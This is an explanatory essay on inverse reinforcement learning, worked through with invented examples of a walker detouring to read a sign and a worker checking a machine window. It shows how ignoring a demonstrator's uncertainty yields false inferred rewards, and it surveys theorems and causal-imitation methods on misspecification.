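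In practice, filtering the trips or restricting the routes may hide this evidence. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of their taxi trips as too short, too noisy or too cyclic. They also compared each remaining trip only with a fixed class of reasonably good routes, mainly to speed up computation but also to limit cycles. These choices are sensible for taxis, but the walker's detour is itself a small loop, so a strict filter could discard 95 of her 100 walks. A milder restriction that allowed one loop would produce the model with at most one visit, which matches her visits perfectly, so the fit would not reveal a problem.

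The reward of 1.28 is also less dangerous than 4.94. A trip to the sign carries a penalty of 2, which outweighs the 1.28, so a robot that knows the side and maximises this reward goes straight to the goal. It would make a needless detour only if passing the sign added one step to the route.

### Moving the sign

If someone moves the sign so that the detour adds four steps, the walk takes seven steps when the walker reads the sign. Guessing still averages six, so the walker guesses. The one-visit reward gives the detour odds of exp(4.94 − 4) = 2.57, or a predicted detour on 72% of walks. Under that reward, the probability of five walks in a row without the detour is about 0.2%.

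A second environment can narrow down the reward, but the calculation so far has fixed the temperature at 1, and a learner that can vary the temperature could pass the test here and still be wrong. Reading the original sign saves the walker one step on balance, so at temperature 1 she would read it on only 73% of walks. She reads it on 95%, which makes her choices more consistent than a temperature of 1 implies and corresponds to a temperature of 1/ln 19, or 0.34.

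Suppose she still makes the longer detour on 5% of walks, as that temperature implies, and the learner now estimates the temperature along with the reward. To fit both sets of walks, (reward − 2)/temperature must equal ln 19 and (reward − 4)/temperature must equal −ln 19. A temperature of 0.34 and a reward of 3 fit both perfectly.

That 3 is the value of information. The learner has correctly measured how many steps the walker will take to get a reading, but has assigned that number to a cell on the map as a reward. A robot with this reward still never leaves for good, because it gains 1 each time it returns to the cell.

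Separating the two explanations requires changing the value of the information without changing the sign. If the goal is d steps from the junction, a walker who guesses takes 2d steps on average and one who knows the way takes d, so the value of information is d steps. When the goal is only one step away, a walker who wants the sign only for its information should guess, whereas a liking for the sign itself would be as strong as before.

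### Telling her the answer

A simpler test is to tell the walker which side the goal is on. She then has nothing to learn from the sign, so she stops making the detour. Both learned rewards still predict a detour on 95% of walks, so two direct walks in a row would have a probability of 1 in 400 under either. This test also distinguishes reading the sign from using the letter box, since someone with a letter to post will go there even if she knows where the goal is.

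| Share of walks with the detour | The walker | Reward 4.94, temperature 1 | Reward 3, temperature 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Detour costs four steps | 5% | 72% | 5% |
| Goal one step from the junction | 5% | 95% | 95% |
| Walker told the side | 0.3% | 95% | 95% |

Researchers who study animals use a very similar test. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), ten free-ranging monkeys chose among four tubes, one of which held food. A monkey could bend down and look inside before choosing. On some trials the experimenter showed where the food was by putting a finger into the baited tube only. On others she put her fingers into all four. The monkeys looked on 82% of trials when they didn't know where the food was and on 44% when they did. When they chose without looking, they found the food 99% of the time if they had seen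 where it was and about 25% of the time, the chance level, if they hadn't.

A learner that assumed the monkeys had full knowledge on every trial would wrongly infer that they liked looking into tubes, and it would misjudge how much their looking dropped when they had seen the answer. Even on those trials, though, the monkeys' rate of looking stayed well above zero. Their first look went into the baited tube 95% of the time, so they apparently remembered where the food was and were checking. Subias and colleagues cite an earlier researcher's comparison with a traveller who keeps checking for a passport, because looking takes little effort and being wrong would have serious consequences. Similarly, a small remaining doubt can justify a short detour for the walker. A real demonstrator may therefore keep making some detours after hearing the answer, so the test should look for a large fall in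 detours.

The monkeys also rarely kept looking once they had seen the food. When they did search more than necessary, they were mostly checking the fourth tube after finding the other three empty.

Two other results fit the calculation less well. When the experimenters made looking harder by lowering the tubes, the monkeys looked in 73% of trials instead of 92% when they didn't have the answer, and in 29% instead of 56% when they did. But the experimenters had chosen the heights for each monkey according to how often it looked, so some of that fall was a result of the design. Replacing a piece of sweet potato or carrot with a peanut, which the monkeys preferred, made no significant difference to how often they looked as a group, although information should be worth more when the reward is better. Earlier experiments did find that great apes look more for a better reward.

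Bohn, Allritz and colleagues (2017), in *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes*, gave chimpanzees and orangutans a comparable test. The apes searched more when they lacked prior information about where food was or how long a tool was. Researchers disagree about whether such animals know that they lack information. *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys* sets out the rival view, that selective searching is a simple response to uncertainty. The dispute matters little for reward inference, because neither account explains the searching by a liking for looking into tubes.

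An agent can also keep taking a detour after it has learned what it first took the detour to find out. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) simulated a rat in a T-shaped maze with food in the left or right arm and a cue in the lower arm that showed which side the food was on. The rat had two moves per trial and could not leave a food arm once inside. When the food stayed on one side, the rat visited the cue first for about 20 trials and then began going straight to the food. In another run, the food switched sides after 32 trials. The rat went to the wrong arm four times and then returned to checking the cue, which is hard to explain as a liking for the cue's arm.

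Friston and colleagues then let the rat form habits. It kept visiting the cue on every trial, although the food never moved. An observer who applied the test at that stage would wrongly conclude that the rat liked the cue. In a related run, they changed which outcome the rat preferred. It adapted at once when the change came after 16 trials, but not when it came after 48. Such tests are therefore more reliable before behaviour becomes routine. The rat differs from the walker in that its planning rule rewards expected information as well as food, whereas the walker values information only for the steps it saves.

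If the goal stays on the same side every day, the walker will stop taking the detour even if no one tells her where the goal is. Suppose she reads the sign on the first 10 walks and goes straight to the goal on the next 90. A learner that ignores the order of the walks sees a detour rate of 10% and infers a reward of 2 + ln(0.1/0.9) = −0.20, a slight dislike of a sign she found useful. The order would show that she stopped reading the sign once she had learned where the goal was. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies inference from demonstrators who are still learning. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

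### If the goal's side is missing too

If the record of the original 100 walks leaves out the goal's side, it shows only that after reading the sign, the walker turns left about half the time and right about half the time. The log-odds are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so left and right look equally good, although on every walk one of them was six steps better. The detour still adds two steps, so the reward for the sign's cell is still 4.94.

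A machine with this reward and a limit of one visit goes to the sign, collects the reward and then turns at random. It averages eight steps, two for the detour and six for the guess. The walker needed five, and a machine that ignored the sign would average six.

The trip-by-trip adjustments of Benac and colleagues should help with the turns. In their simulation of a single left or right turn, the adjustments split the trips into two groups that matched the hidden fact, and the walker's trips should split in the same way. But nearly every trip includes the sign, so the method would put the liking for it into the shared reward, which it freezes at the start. Adding the goal's side to the record would also explain the turns, but it would not change the reward of 4.94, because the learner would still assume that the walker knew the side before she read the sign.

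## Worked calculation: checking before acting

The walker could have gone back to the sign on any walk and never did, which counted against a liking for the sign. Many checks leave no such pattern. A worker starts a large machine several times a day. Before each start she can look through a window to see whether a colleague is inside, which is the case 5% of the time. Looking costs 1. Starting earns 10, but if someone is inside it also costs 1,000. Waiting earns 0 and ends the attempt. (These numbers are invented too.)

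| Rule | Machine empty (95%) | Someone inside (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then start only if it is empty | 9 | −1 | 8.5 |
| Start without looking | 10 | −990 | −40 |
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she couldn't look, her best option would be never to start, which earns 0. If someone told her the answer for free, she would start on 95% of attempts and average 9.5, so the value of information is 9.5. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) defines the term as the expected reward for the information-gathering action, after subtracting its cost, minus the expected reward for the best alternative. By that definition, the value is 8.5.

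### A false reward that fits every look

A camera inside the machine records whether the machine is empty, but the worker never sees the picture. The log also includes whether she looked and whether she then started the machine. She looks once on 99% of attempts and not at all on the rest.

Fully observed IRL assumes that she already knows what the camera shows. Looking then can't change what she does next, so the value of everything that follows is the same whether she looks or not, and it cancels out of the log-odds. At temperature 1,

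reward for looking = 1 + ln(0.99/0.01) = 1 + ln 99 = 5.60.

She has no such liking. But the learner gets 5.60 for both empty and occupied machines, because she decides to look before she knows whether the machine is empty. The model predicts a look on 99% of attempts in both cases, as in the log. We should expect equal rates from someone who doesn't know whether the machine is empty, and also from someone who knows and likes windows.

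The same assumption causes trouble in planning, where the reward is given and the task is to find the behaviour. In the tiger problem, a standard example, an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it, and can listen before opening either. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) shows that planners which choose actions as if the uncertainty had gone assign no value to listening. If we make the same assumption when inferring the reward of an agent that does listen, the reward itself has to explain the listening.

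In the tiger problem, unlike the window example, how often the agent checks depends on what it learns. In Choi and Kim's version, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2011), the reward is 10 for opening the safe door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct side 85% of the time. One growl isn't enough, because opening the other door would still lose 6.5 on average. The best rule, as *Convex Is Back* (2025) describes it, is to listen until the belief passes a threshold and then open a door. With a single round and no discounting, these numbers put the threshold at a lead of three growls for one side. The agent therefore listens exactly three times on 62% of rounds, five or more times when the growls conflict, and never an even number of times. If the agent simply liked listening, the number of times it listened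 would not depend on the growls, so a learner with a record of what the agent heard could tell the two explanations apart. The window example doesn't allow this test, because one look gives a certain answer and is consistent with both explanations.

The log contains one clue, in the 1% of attempts when the worker skips the look. Starting blind would lose 40 on average, so she waits, although the machine is usually empty. A worker who knew the machine was empty, and who earned 10 for starting, would wait about once in 22,000 attempts. A log of 1,000 attempts should contain nine or ten waits on an empty machine, all after a skipped look. The learner can easily miss this clue. If it estimates the value of starting from all the attempts on empty machines, it gets ln 99, or 4.60, instead of 10, and treats the waits as noise.

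Rawat and Rust describe a result of Matejka and McKay that derives the softmax formula from a model in which a person first chooses how much information to acquire about the options, with a penalty measured by entropy. The softmax rule still doesn't account for checking, because the person in that model acquires information only once, and looking is not a logged action with its own reward. Rawat and Rust note that a version for sequences of choices would have to include the person's changing beliefs in the state. Fully observed IRL leaves those beliefs out.

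### The robot at the boarded window

Suppose a robot takes over the job and has a live feed from the camera. With the true reward, it never looks through the window, starts the machine when it is empty, and averages 9.5. With the learned reward, it gains 5.60 − 1 = 4.60 from each look, so it looks before every start and averages 8.5.

*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) points out that even a learner that knows the actual reward may need to behave differently from the expert if it has less information. Here the robot has more information than the worker, but it too should behave differently, sharing her aims without copying her checks.

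The reward is for looking, regardless of what the robot sees, so the robot would look just as reliably through a boarded-up window. This flaw is easy to overlook because the robot loses only 1 per attempt, and looking twice at a dangerous machine sounds like good practice.

The robot would also choose machines because they have windows. Suppose two machines are both known to be empty. One earns 10 and has no window, and the other earns 6 and has one. The robot scores the second at 6 + 4.60 = 10.60 and picks it, but its true return is 6 − 1 = 5, because looking through the window subtracts 1.

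A robot without the camera feed makes a different mistake. If it accounts for its own uncertainty when it plans, it adds the 5.60 to the 9.5 that the information is actually worth, so it would give up as much as 15.1 in reward to look.

The false reward can help some robots, though. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* reports that planners which choose by simulating the future often put too little effort into gathering information, because the benefit comes later. A robot of that kind, given the true reward and no camera, might never discover that looking is worth 8.5. A bonus of 5.60 would send it to the window, but would keep sending it there after the window had stopped being useful.

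### Changing the risk

Write q for the worker's estimate of the chance that someone is inside. The three rules are then worth

- look first: 10(1 − q) − 1 = 9 − 10q
- start without looking: 10 − 1,000q
- never start: 0

Looking is better than starting without looking when 990q is greater than 1, which means a risk above about 0.1%. It is better than never starting when 10q is less than 9, which means a risk below 90%. The worker should therefore start without looking if the risk is below about 0.1%, and leave without looking if it is above 90%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a similar pair of thresholds for a physician who can withhold treatment, test or treat.

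The learned reward of 5.60 doesn't contain q, so it predicts a look on 99% of attempts at any risk. Varying the risk is a good test of this reward because the value of information changes with the risk, falling to 5 at a risk of 50% and to 0.1 at a risk of one in 10,000. No fixed reward for looking can match those changes. Raising the penalty for looking is a weaker test, as it was at the sign, because a learner that also adjusts the temperature can fit her response to any penalty, here with a reward of 9.5 and a temperature of 8.5/ln 99 = 1.85.

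The test has to change the worker's belief about the danger, because if the danger drops and nobody tells her, we would expect her to look as before. One way to lower her belief that somebody is inside is to lock the access gate and put the only key in her pocket. Raising the real danger to see whether she looks would be indefensible, but the existing log may already contain the variation, for example from night shifts when she knows that nobody else is in the building, or from a cleaning hour when somebody is nearly always inside.

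### The lamp and the board

A second test is to fit a status lamp that shows whether anyone is inside, so that she knows without looking. Like telling the walker the side, this gives her the information directly. A third test is to cover the window, so that she learns nothing by looking.

| Change | Best action for a worker who wants the information | Looks, if she wants the information | Looks, if she likes looking |
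|---|---|---|---|
| None | Look first | 99% | 99% |
| Risk one in 10,000 | Start without looking | 38% | 99% |
| Risk 99 in 100 | Wait without looking | 38% | 99% |
| Reliable lamp | Follow the lamp | 37% | 99% |
| Covered window | Wait without looking | 37% | 99% |

At a temperature of 1.85, mistakes that lower the reward by only 1 are common, which is why the figures in the third column may seem high for a useless action. If the worker's lapses were instead accidents that happened 1% of the time whatever the stakes, those figures would drop to 1%. In either case, a handful of attempts is enough to tell whether the worker likes looking, since a worker who does would skip the look twice in a row only once in 10,000 times.

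Covering the window gives a second prediction, about starts. A worker who relied on the window will no longer start the machine, because starting blind loses 40, but one who already knew whether it was empty will still start it whenever it is. Looks alone can mislead, because a worker who just enjoys the view will also stop looking when the window is covered. Unlike a worker who wanted the information, though, she will keep starting the machine. The lamp also distinguishes these two workers, because it leaves the view unchanged.

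If the worker still looks through the window when she has the lamp, that doesn't prove she likes looking. The site rules may require it, she may do it from habit, or she may value knowing for its own sake. She may also distrust the lamp, and even a small error rate would justify that. If the lamp misses a share m of the people inside, the odds that somebody is there after an all-clear are 0.05m to 0.95, which puts the risk back above the lower threshold once m is more than 1.9%. The same figure applies to the robot's camera, so a robot with the true reward and a camera that misses 3% of people should look through the window too. It would stop if the camera improved enough or if somebody boarded up the window.

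A learner that models the worker's beliefs doesn't need to assume that the worker likes looking. Choi and Kim reconstruct the demonstrator's beliefs at each step and find the rewards that make the recorded behaviour optimal given those beliefs. The worker's belief is 5% before the look and either 0 or 100% after it, and the look makes sense without any reward for looking itself. *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020) also presents a method for inferring preferences from decisions, including what information to acquire and when to stop.

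But although modelling the belief makes the liking unnecessary to explain the behaviour, it doesn't rule it out. If the learner doesn't know what a look costs, a cost of 1 with no liking fits as well as a cost of 3 with a liking of 2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) therefore infers a set of possible utilities and information costs instead of a single answer. Choi and Kim pick one answer by preferring sparse rewards under which the expert's policy scores well above the alternatives, but that preference is the analyst's choice and can't be inferred from the worker's behaviour.

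### When the log omits the glance

Most machines log button presses but not where the operator is looking. If a glance takes four seconds, the log shows a four-second pause on 99% of attempts, in which the operator apparently does nothing. If the learner treats the pause as a single action with a penalty of 1, the arithmetic is the same as before, and the learner assigns the reward of 5.60 to standing still. A robot with this reward pauses for four seconds before each decision but gains no information from the pause.

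Systems that copy actions have a version of this problem. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained a model to play Minecraft from recordings of people. It found that the players did nothing in 35% of their actions, while early versions of the model often did nothing in more than 95% of theirs.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a cheap robot arm to put a green ball in a basket. Each demonstration began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. One kind of model, Diffusion Policy, failed to start the arm moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut these pauses from the same demonstrations, it failed to start the arm in 15 of 150. According to Cowling, the simplest reading is that the model had learned that staying still was the correct action at the starting position. While the arm stays there, its camera images change very little, so there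 is little to prompt a different action.

This is an analogy and not a measurement of IRL, since neither system inferred a reward. The failure is also not inevitable, because two other kinds of model trained on the same uncut demonstrations started in all 610 of their attempts.

Both projects fixed the problem by deleting idle time. This was safe for Cowling because the operator's delay had no purpose, but the worker pauses to check that the machine is empty. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) observes that pauses and small movements in expert demonstrations often mark the critical moments that need precision, and that trained policies tend to get stuck at the same points. If an engineer strips the pauses from the machine log, inverse reinforcement learning no longer infers a false preference for pausing, but the log also loses its only evidence of the safety check,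 so the worker appears to know when the machine is empty without checking.

The lamp test still works without a record of where she looked. If the pauses were glances, they should become much rarer once the lamp is on. They should also get longer when the glass is dirty, whereas dirty glass would make no difference to somebody who just liked to pause.

### When the log omits what she saw

In this version, the log includes the looks, but there is no camera. After looking, the worker starts the machine 95% of the time and waits 5% of the time, and nothing in the log distinguishes the occasions when the worker starts it from those when the worker waits. The log-odds of starting are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so the learner infers that starting is worth 2.94 more than waiting on every attempt. Starting is actually worth 10 more than waiting when the machine is empty and 990 less when it isn't.

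A learner given the reward of 10 for starting reaches a different conclusion. At temperature 1 it predicts almost no waits, so it has to raise the temperature to 10/2.94 = 3.40, which means modelling the worker as careless. At that temperature, she would look 99% of the time only if the reward for looking were 1 + 3.40 × 4.60 = 16.6. Because the learner treats her waits, which are her most careful decisions, as random errors, it infers that she values looking for its own sake more than starting the machine.

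A more flexible learner may infer that the worker sometimes dislikes starting. Benac and colleagues describe methods that explain variation in behaviour by assuming several reward functions or several decision-makers. With two of either, such a method could describe the worker as keen to start on 95% of attempts and reluctant on the other 5%. Benac and colleagues' own adjustments would probably group the waits in the same way but attribute the grouping to missing information. They concede that the choice between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the data collection or the expert more.

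A robot that maximises either of the first two rewards looks through the window and then starts the machine whatever it sees. It averages −41, which is 1 worse than starting blind, because looking carries a penalty and doesn't change what the robot does next. A robot that copies her frequencies, and so waits after a random 5% of its looks, averages −39.

Putting the camera back would quickly show whether the waits were errors. If she waited at random, someone would be inside during only 1 wait in 20, and the chance of that happening three times in a row would be 1 in 8,000. Putting it back would explain the waits but, as with the sign, would leave the false liking of 5.60 in place.

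## What general theorems say about the size of the error

The numbers in the three examples are invented, so they can't show how large these errors get in general. Several theorems address this. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring together their own results from earlier papers. They describe a behavioural model as a function f that takes a reward and returns a policy, as the softmax rule does. The real demonstrator turns her reward R* into behaviour by some other function, g. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R_h for which

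f(R_h) = g(R*).

R_h would have produced the recorded behaviour if the learner's model were right. Under f, the worker at the window acts on the camera picture, while under g she acts on a 5% risk and whatever she sees through the glass.

### When a wrong model does no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls f robust to g if f(R₁) = g(R₂) always implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. Equivalence can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Only three kinds of change to the reward preserve this ranking: multiplying it by a positive number, adding a potential-based term (the freedom in V), and shifting reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

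The softmax model here uses a Q that assumes the demonstrator acts optimally after the current choice. A learner with this model is guaranteed to get the optimal policies right if and only if the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the optimal ones most often, whatever the exact percentages. Getting the full ranking right is much harder, because the model can be wrong only about the temperature. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can't tolerate any error.

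"Optimal" here means optimal for someone who knows the recorded state. This definition gives a quick test for the earlier examples. When the record leaves out a fact, the table uses the average reward.

| Case | Best action given the record | How often the demonstrator takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, traffic missing from the record | Back streets | 45% |
| Clear day, driver doesn't know the traffic | Highway | 44% |
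| Jammed day, driver doesn't know the traffic | Back streets | 56% |
| Crossing, child missing from the record | Brake | 20% |
| Pothole missing from the record | Brake | 99% |
| Machine, worker can't see the camera picture | Don't look | 1% |

Only the jammed day and the pothole pass, and these are the cases in which the learned reward led to the right action.

The walker at the sign doesn't fit the framework, because Skalse and Abate consider only stationary policies, and what she does at the junction depends on whether she has already read the sign. To apply the theorem, we have to turn her behaviour into a stationary policy, and the result depends on how we do it.

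Averaged over all her visits to the junction, she heads straight for the goal 51% of the time, so she passes. The reward for the sign's cell is 2 + ln(95/100) = 1.95, just below the 2 that would send a robot back to the sign. Anyone who reads the sign at most once per walk and then goes to the goal will pass, because trips to the sign can never outnumber departures for the goal. The inferred reward gets worse if we make the state more detailed by recording whether she has read the sign. When she hasn't yet read it, she goes straight to the goal on only 5% of arrivals, so she fails. The reward for a first reading is then 4.94, and the robot makes a useless detour.

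### Small errors in the model, large errors in the reward

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* replaces this pass-or-fail test with a distance between rewards. It removes the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking of policies, scales what is left to length 1, and halves the distance between the results. This gives 0 for two rewards that rank policies identically and 1 for two that rank them in opposite orders.

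By this measure, a tiny change in behaviour can correspond to almost the largest possible change in reward. Suppose a driver chooses between two roads at temperature 1. If she values the first road 0.01 more than the second, she takes it 50.25% of the time. If she values it 0.01 less, she takes it 49.75% of the time. Her behaviour differs by half a percentage point even though the two rewards are opposites. The theorem covers every continuous behavioural model, including softmax. Requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't help, because nearly all of that size can come from a constant added to the reward for every action.

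A slightly wrong discount factor can do similar damage. A learner that assumes a factor of γ₁ can add γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward for any function Φ without changing the predicted behaviour. If the correct factor is γ₂, this leaves an extra reward of

(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

for entering state s′. With factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a Φ of 1,000, the extra reward is 10. However close the two factors are, nobody can guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards. The same is true of errors in the transition probabilities. The earlier paper had supposed that nearly correct values would "presumably" give a similar ranking.

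These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and few learners would choose a Φ of 1,000 arbitrarily. *Quantifying the Sensitivity* acknowledges that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the restricted set still contains the true reward.

### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They describe the reward by a set of parameters θ and measure its error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the model of the human by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the demonstrator's actions, of

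log(probability the demonstrator gives the action / probability the model gives it).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Their main theorem is

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of an action, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards by at least c everywhere. Moving a given distance from the best-fitting parameters then worsens the fit by at least a minimum amount. If the model is nearly right, the true parameters fit nearly as well as the best-fitting ones, so the two must be close. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of parameters fits best, which sets aside the freedom in V.

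Hong and colleagues also prove a negative result. In any problem with continuous actions, a demonstrator can differ from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and still make the squared error more than half the largest possible. But such a demonstrator is contrived, because its probabilities are altered at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice.

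Their experiments support this. In three small grid worlds, the learner inferred the value of a goal from simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted or underestimated how often their moves would go astray. The error in the reward rose more slowly than the divergence. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as its model of the players moved from near-optimal play towards the network's imitation of them.

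In each of these experiments the learner estimated a single number, so it could get the landing pad's location wrong but could not infer a preference for hovering. The demonstrators also had no information-gathering action with a reward of its own, so the experiments don't test the kind of error in our examples.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity* criticizes measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling every number in a reward changes the parameters but not the best policy, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs have similar parameters but lead to opposite actions. It also notes that several rewards usually fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. They give a simple navigation problem in which it fails, and warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

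### The worker's looks under both measures

A worker who knew whether the machine was empty and had no liking for looking would, at temperature 1, look with log-odds of −1, or on 27% of attempts. The real worker looks on 99%. The divergence is

0.99 ln(0.99/0.27) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.73) = 1.25 nats.

If the model had predicted 98%, the divergence would have been 0.003. The model of the worker is therefore far off, and the bound does not guarantee that the error is small.

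The bound is very loose here. When the model predicts a look with probability p, the curve bends by p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at p = 0.99. If the reward for looking could be anything, p(1 − p) could be arbitrarily close to zero, and no c would work. If we limit the reward to between 0 and the learned 5.60, c is 0.0099 and the bound allows an error of up to 15.9, which is wider than the whole range, so it rules nothing out. Under Skalse and Abate's measure, if we consider only the choice of whether to look, the true and learned rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, because the true reward favours not looking by 1 and the learned reward favours looking by 4.60.

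Limiting what the learner can infer would still help. If it could adjust only the reward for starting the machine, it could not infer a liking for the window. It would predict looks on 27% of attempts whatever reward it chose, and the gap between 27% and 99% would show that the model was wrong.

### The missing tail light

None of these theorems establishes when a hidden fact is harmless. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) answer the related question of when an imitator with different information can do as well as the expert. In their example, drones film cars on a highway. The footage shows speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind uses to decide whether to accelerate.

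They reduce this to variables that are 0 or 1. The driver sees the light, always chooses correctly, and earns 1. In the footage, her choice is unrelated to the recorded speeds and positions and looks like a coin toss. An imitator that reproduces these frequencies perfectly chooses at random and earns 0.5 on average.

Copying is safe if the imitator can see a set of facts that accounts for every link between the expert's action and the reward, apart from the effect of the action itself. Formally, the action and the reward must be independent given those facts once the arrows leading out of the action are deleted from a diagram of what causes what. Zhang and colleagues call this the π-backdoor criterion. They prove that, for a single decision, it is necessary and sufficient when only the diagram is known. If the diagram fails the test, the recorded probabilities may still allow successful imitation,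 for example when the record includes an intermediate result that carries all of the action's effect on the reward.

The tail light and the child at the crossing fail the criterion because each affects both what the driver does and how well that action turns out. If the light influenced the driver but made no difference to the outcome, the imitator could safely ignore it.

Giving the imitator more information can make it worse. In a second highway example, the record includes the braking of a car to the left, which depends on the hidden tail light and the weather. The weather also affects the reward. When the imitator takes that braking into account, the tail light and the weather become statistically linked, and the imitator mistakes the link for a reason to act. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the imitator's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0018 when the imitator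 used only the speed of the car in front, and 0.2937 when it also used the braking.

The imitator may also be able to work out the hidden fact from its causes. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who responds to car horns that a self-driving system can't hear. The system can match the driver if its cameras show all the surrounding traffic that determines whether a horn sounds. Without the side cameras, it averages 0.5 whatever it does. The paper also extends the criterion to sequences of decisions. The check starts with the last decision and works backwards, assuming at each step that the imitator will make all the later decisions. An early decision can fail the check without doing harm if later decisions cancel its effect.

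### What changes when the learner infers a reward

*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that inferring a reward doesn't remove the problem. In its example, the driver hears a horn that the drone doesn't record, and always gets a reward of 1. Every recorded combination of traffic and action therefore has an average reward of 1. Standard IRL fits a constant reward, under which all policies are equally good, and the resulting policy gets an average true reward of 0.5.

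Their remedy is to look for a smallest set of recorded facts that satisfies the criterion for sequences, and to run IRL on those facts alone. They describe the method as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an opponent picks, from all the models of the world that fit the diagram and the record, the one in which the learner does worst compared with the expert:

min over policies, max over models, of (expert's expected reward − learner's expected reward).

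If the result is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the expert in every such model. It can do better if it knows something about the form of the reward. In one example without hidden causes, the driver acts at random and averages 0.5, while the learner earns 1.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested this approach on larger problems. In one, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The imitator can't see which way the robot is facing, and wind disturbs its compass. The wind also pushes the robot, and the wind changes between training and testing. Methods that used every observation, including the compass, almost never succeeded. The earlier causal methods reached 84 to 89% of the expert's performance in a medium maze but only 13 to 71% in a large one. Two new methods averaged 90% of the expert's success rate across all the tasks.

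Tagor and colleagues designed the hidden causes themselves, so they knew the causal diagram. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, acknowledge that the causal structure these methods need may not be available in practice. In the crossing example, someone would have to know that pedestrians matter before they could draw a diagram showing that pedestrians are missing.

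All of these guarantees concern performance, and a policy can perform well even when the inferred reward is false. One of Tagor and colleagues' methods assigns a reward of 1 to every recorded expert step and 0 to each of its own steps, which does not describe what the expert wants. The worker at the window easily satisfies the criterion, because a log with the camera picture contains everything she saw. A robot that copies her looks and starts would average 8.4, as she does, yet fully observed IRL on the same log still assigns her a liking for looking of 5.60.

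## Simulations in which the true reward is known

We know that the worker has no preference for looking, because we wrote her reward and it contains no such term. We can't check a real person's reward this way. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who misjudges how long a paper will take. The student may have wanted to finish earlier but underestimated the work, or wanted to finish later but overestimated it. The finishing date is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it which the student wanted.

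In a simulation, the experimenter writes a reward into a program, records what the program does, gives a learner the record without the reward, and compares the reward the learner infers with the original. If the learner infers a preference that the program doesn't have, the learner is wrong. Benac and colleagues could also check for this error in their navigation tasks, since they knew which fact they had hidden. We can check for it in our worked examples too, but we chose their records to keep the arithmetic short, whereas in a simulation a real planner produces the behaviour and a real algorithm fits it.

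### An agent that walks to the light

The nearest simulated relative of the walker's detour to the sign is the light-dark task, which Straub and colleagues adapted from earlier work in robotics. An agent has 50 time steps to reach a target in a room with one light. It never sees exactly where it is. At each step it gets a noisy reading y of its position x:

y = x + σ |x₁ − 5| w.

Here x₁ is the horizontal coordinate, the light is at x₁ = 5, and w is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number σ sets how quickly readings get noisier with distance from the light. When σ is 0.2, a reading has a standard deviation of 0.2 one unit from the light and 1 five units away, so one reading at the nearer point is as precise as the average of 25 at the farther one.

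Straub and colleagues work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The agent tries to minimise

J = (x_T − p)² + Σ [ ½u² + c(x₁ − 5)² ], with the sum running over the steps before the last.

The first term is the squared distance from the target p at the final step T. The ½u² term penalizes effort, where u is the agent's movement command. The last term represents a preference for the light by penalizing the agent at every step for being away from it. If c is zero, the agent has no such preference.

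An agent that steers its best guess of its position onto the target still misses by the error in that guess. The penalty is the square of the miss, so the expected penalty is the variance of the guess. A trip to the light reduces the expected penalty by the variance it removes. The trip is worthwhile whenever that reduction exceeds the extra effort, just as reading the sign was worthwhile when it saved more steps than it added.

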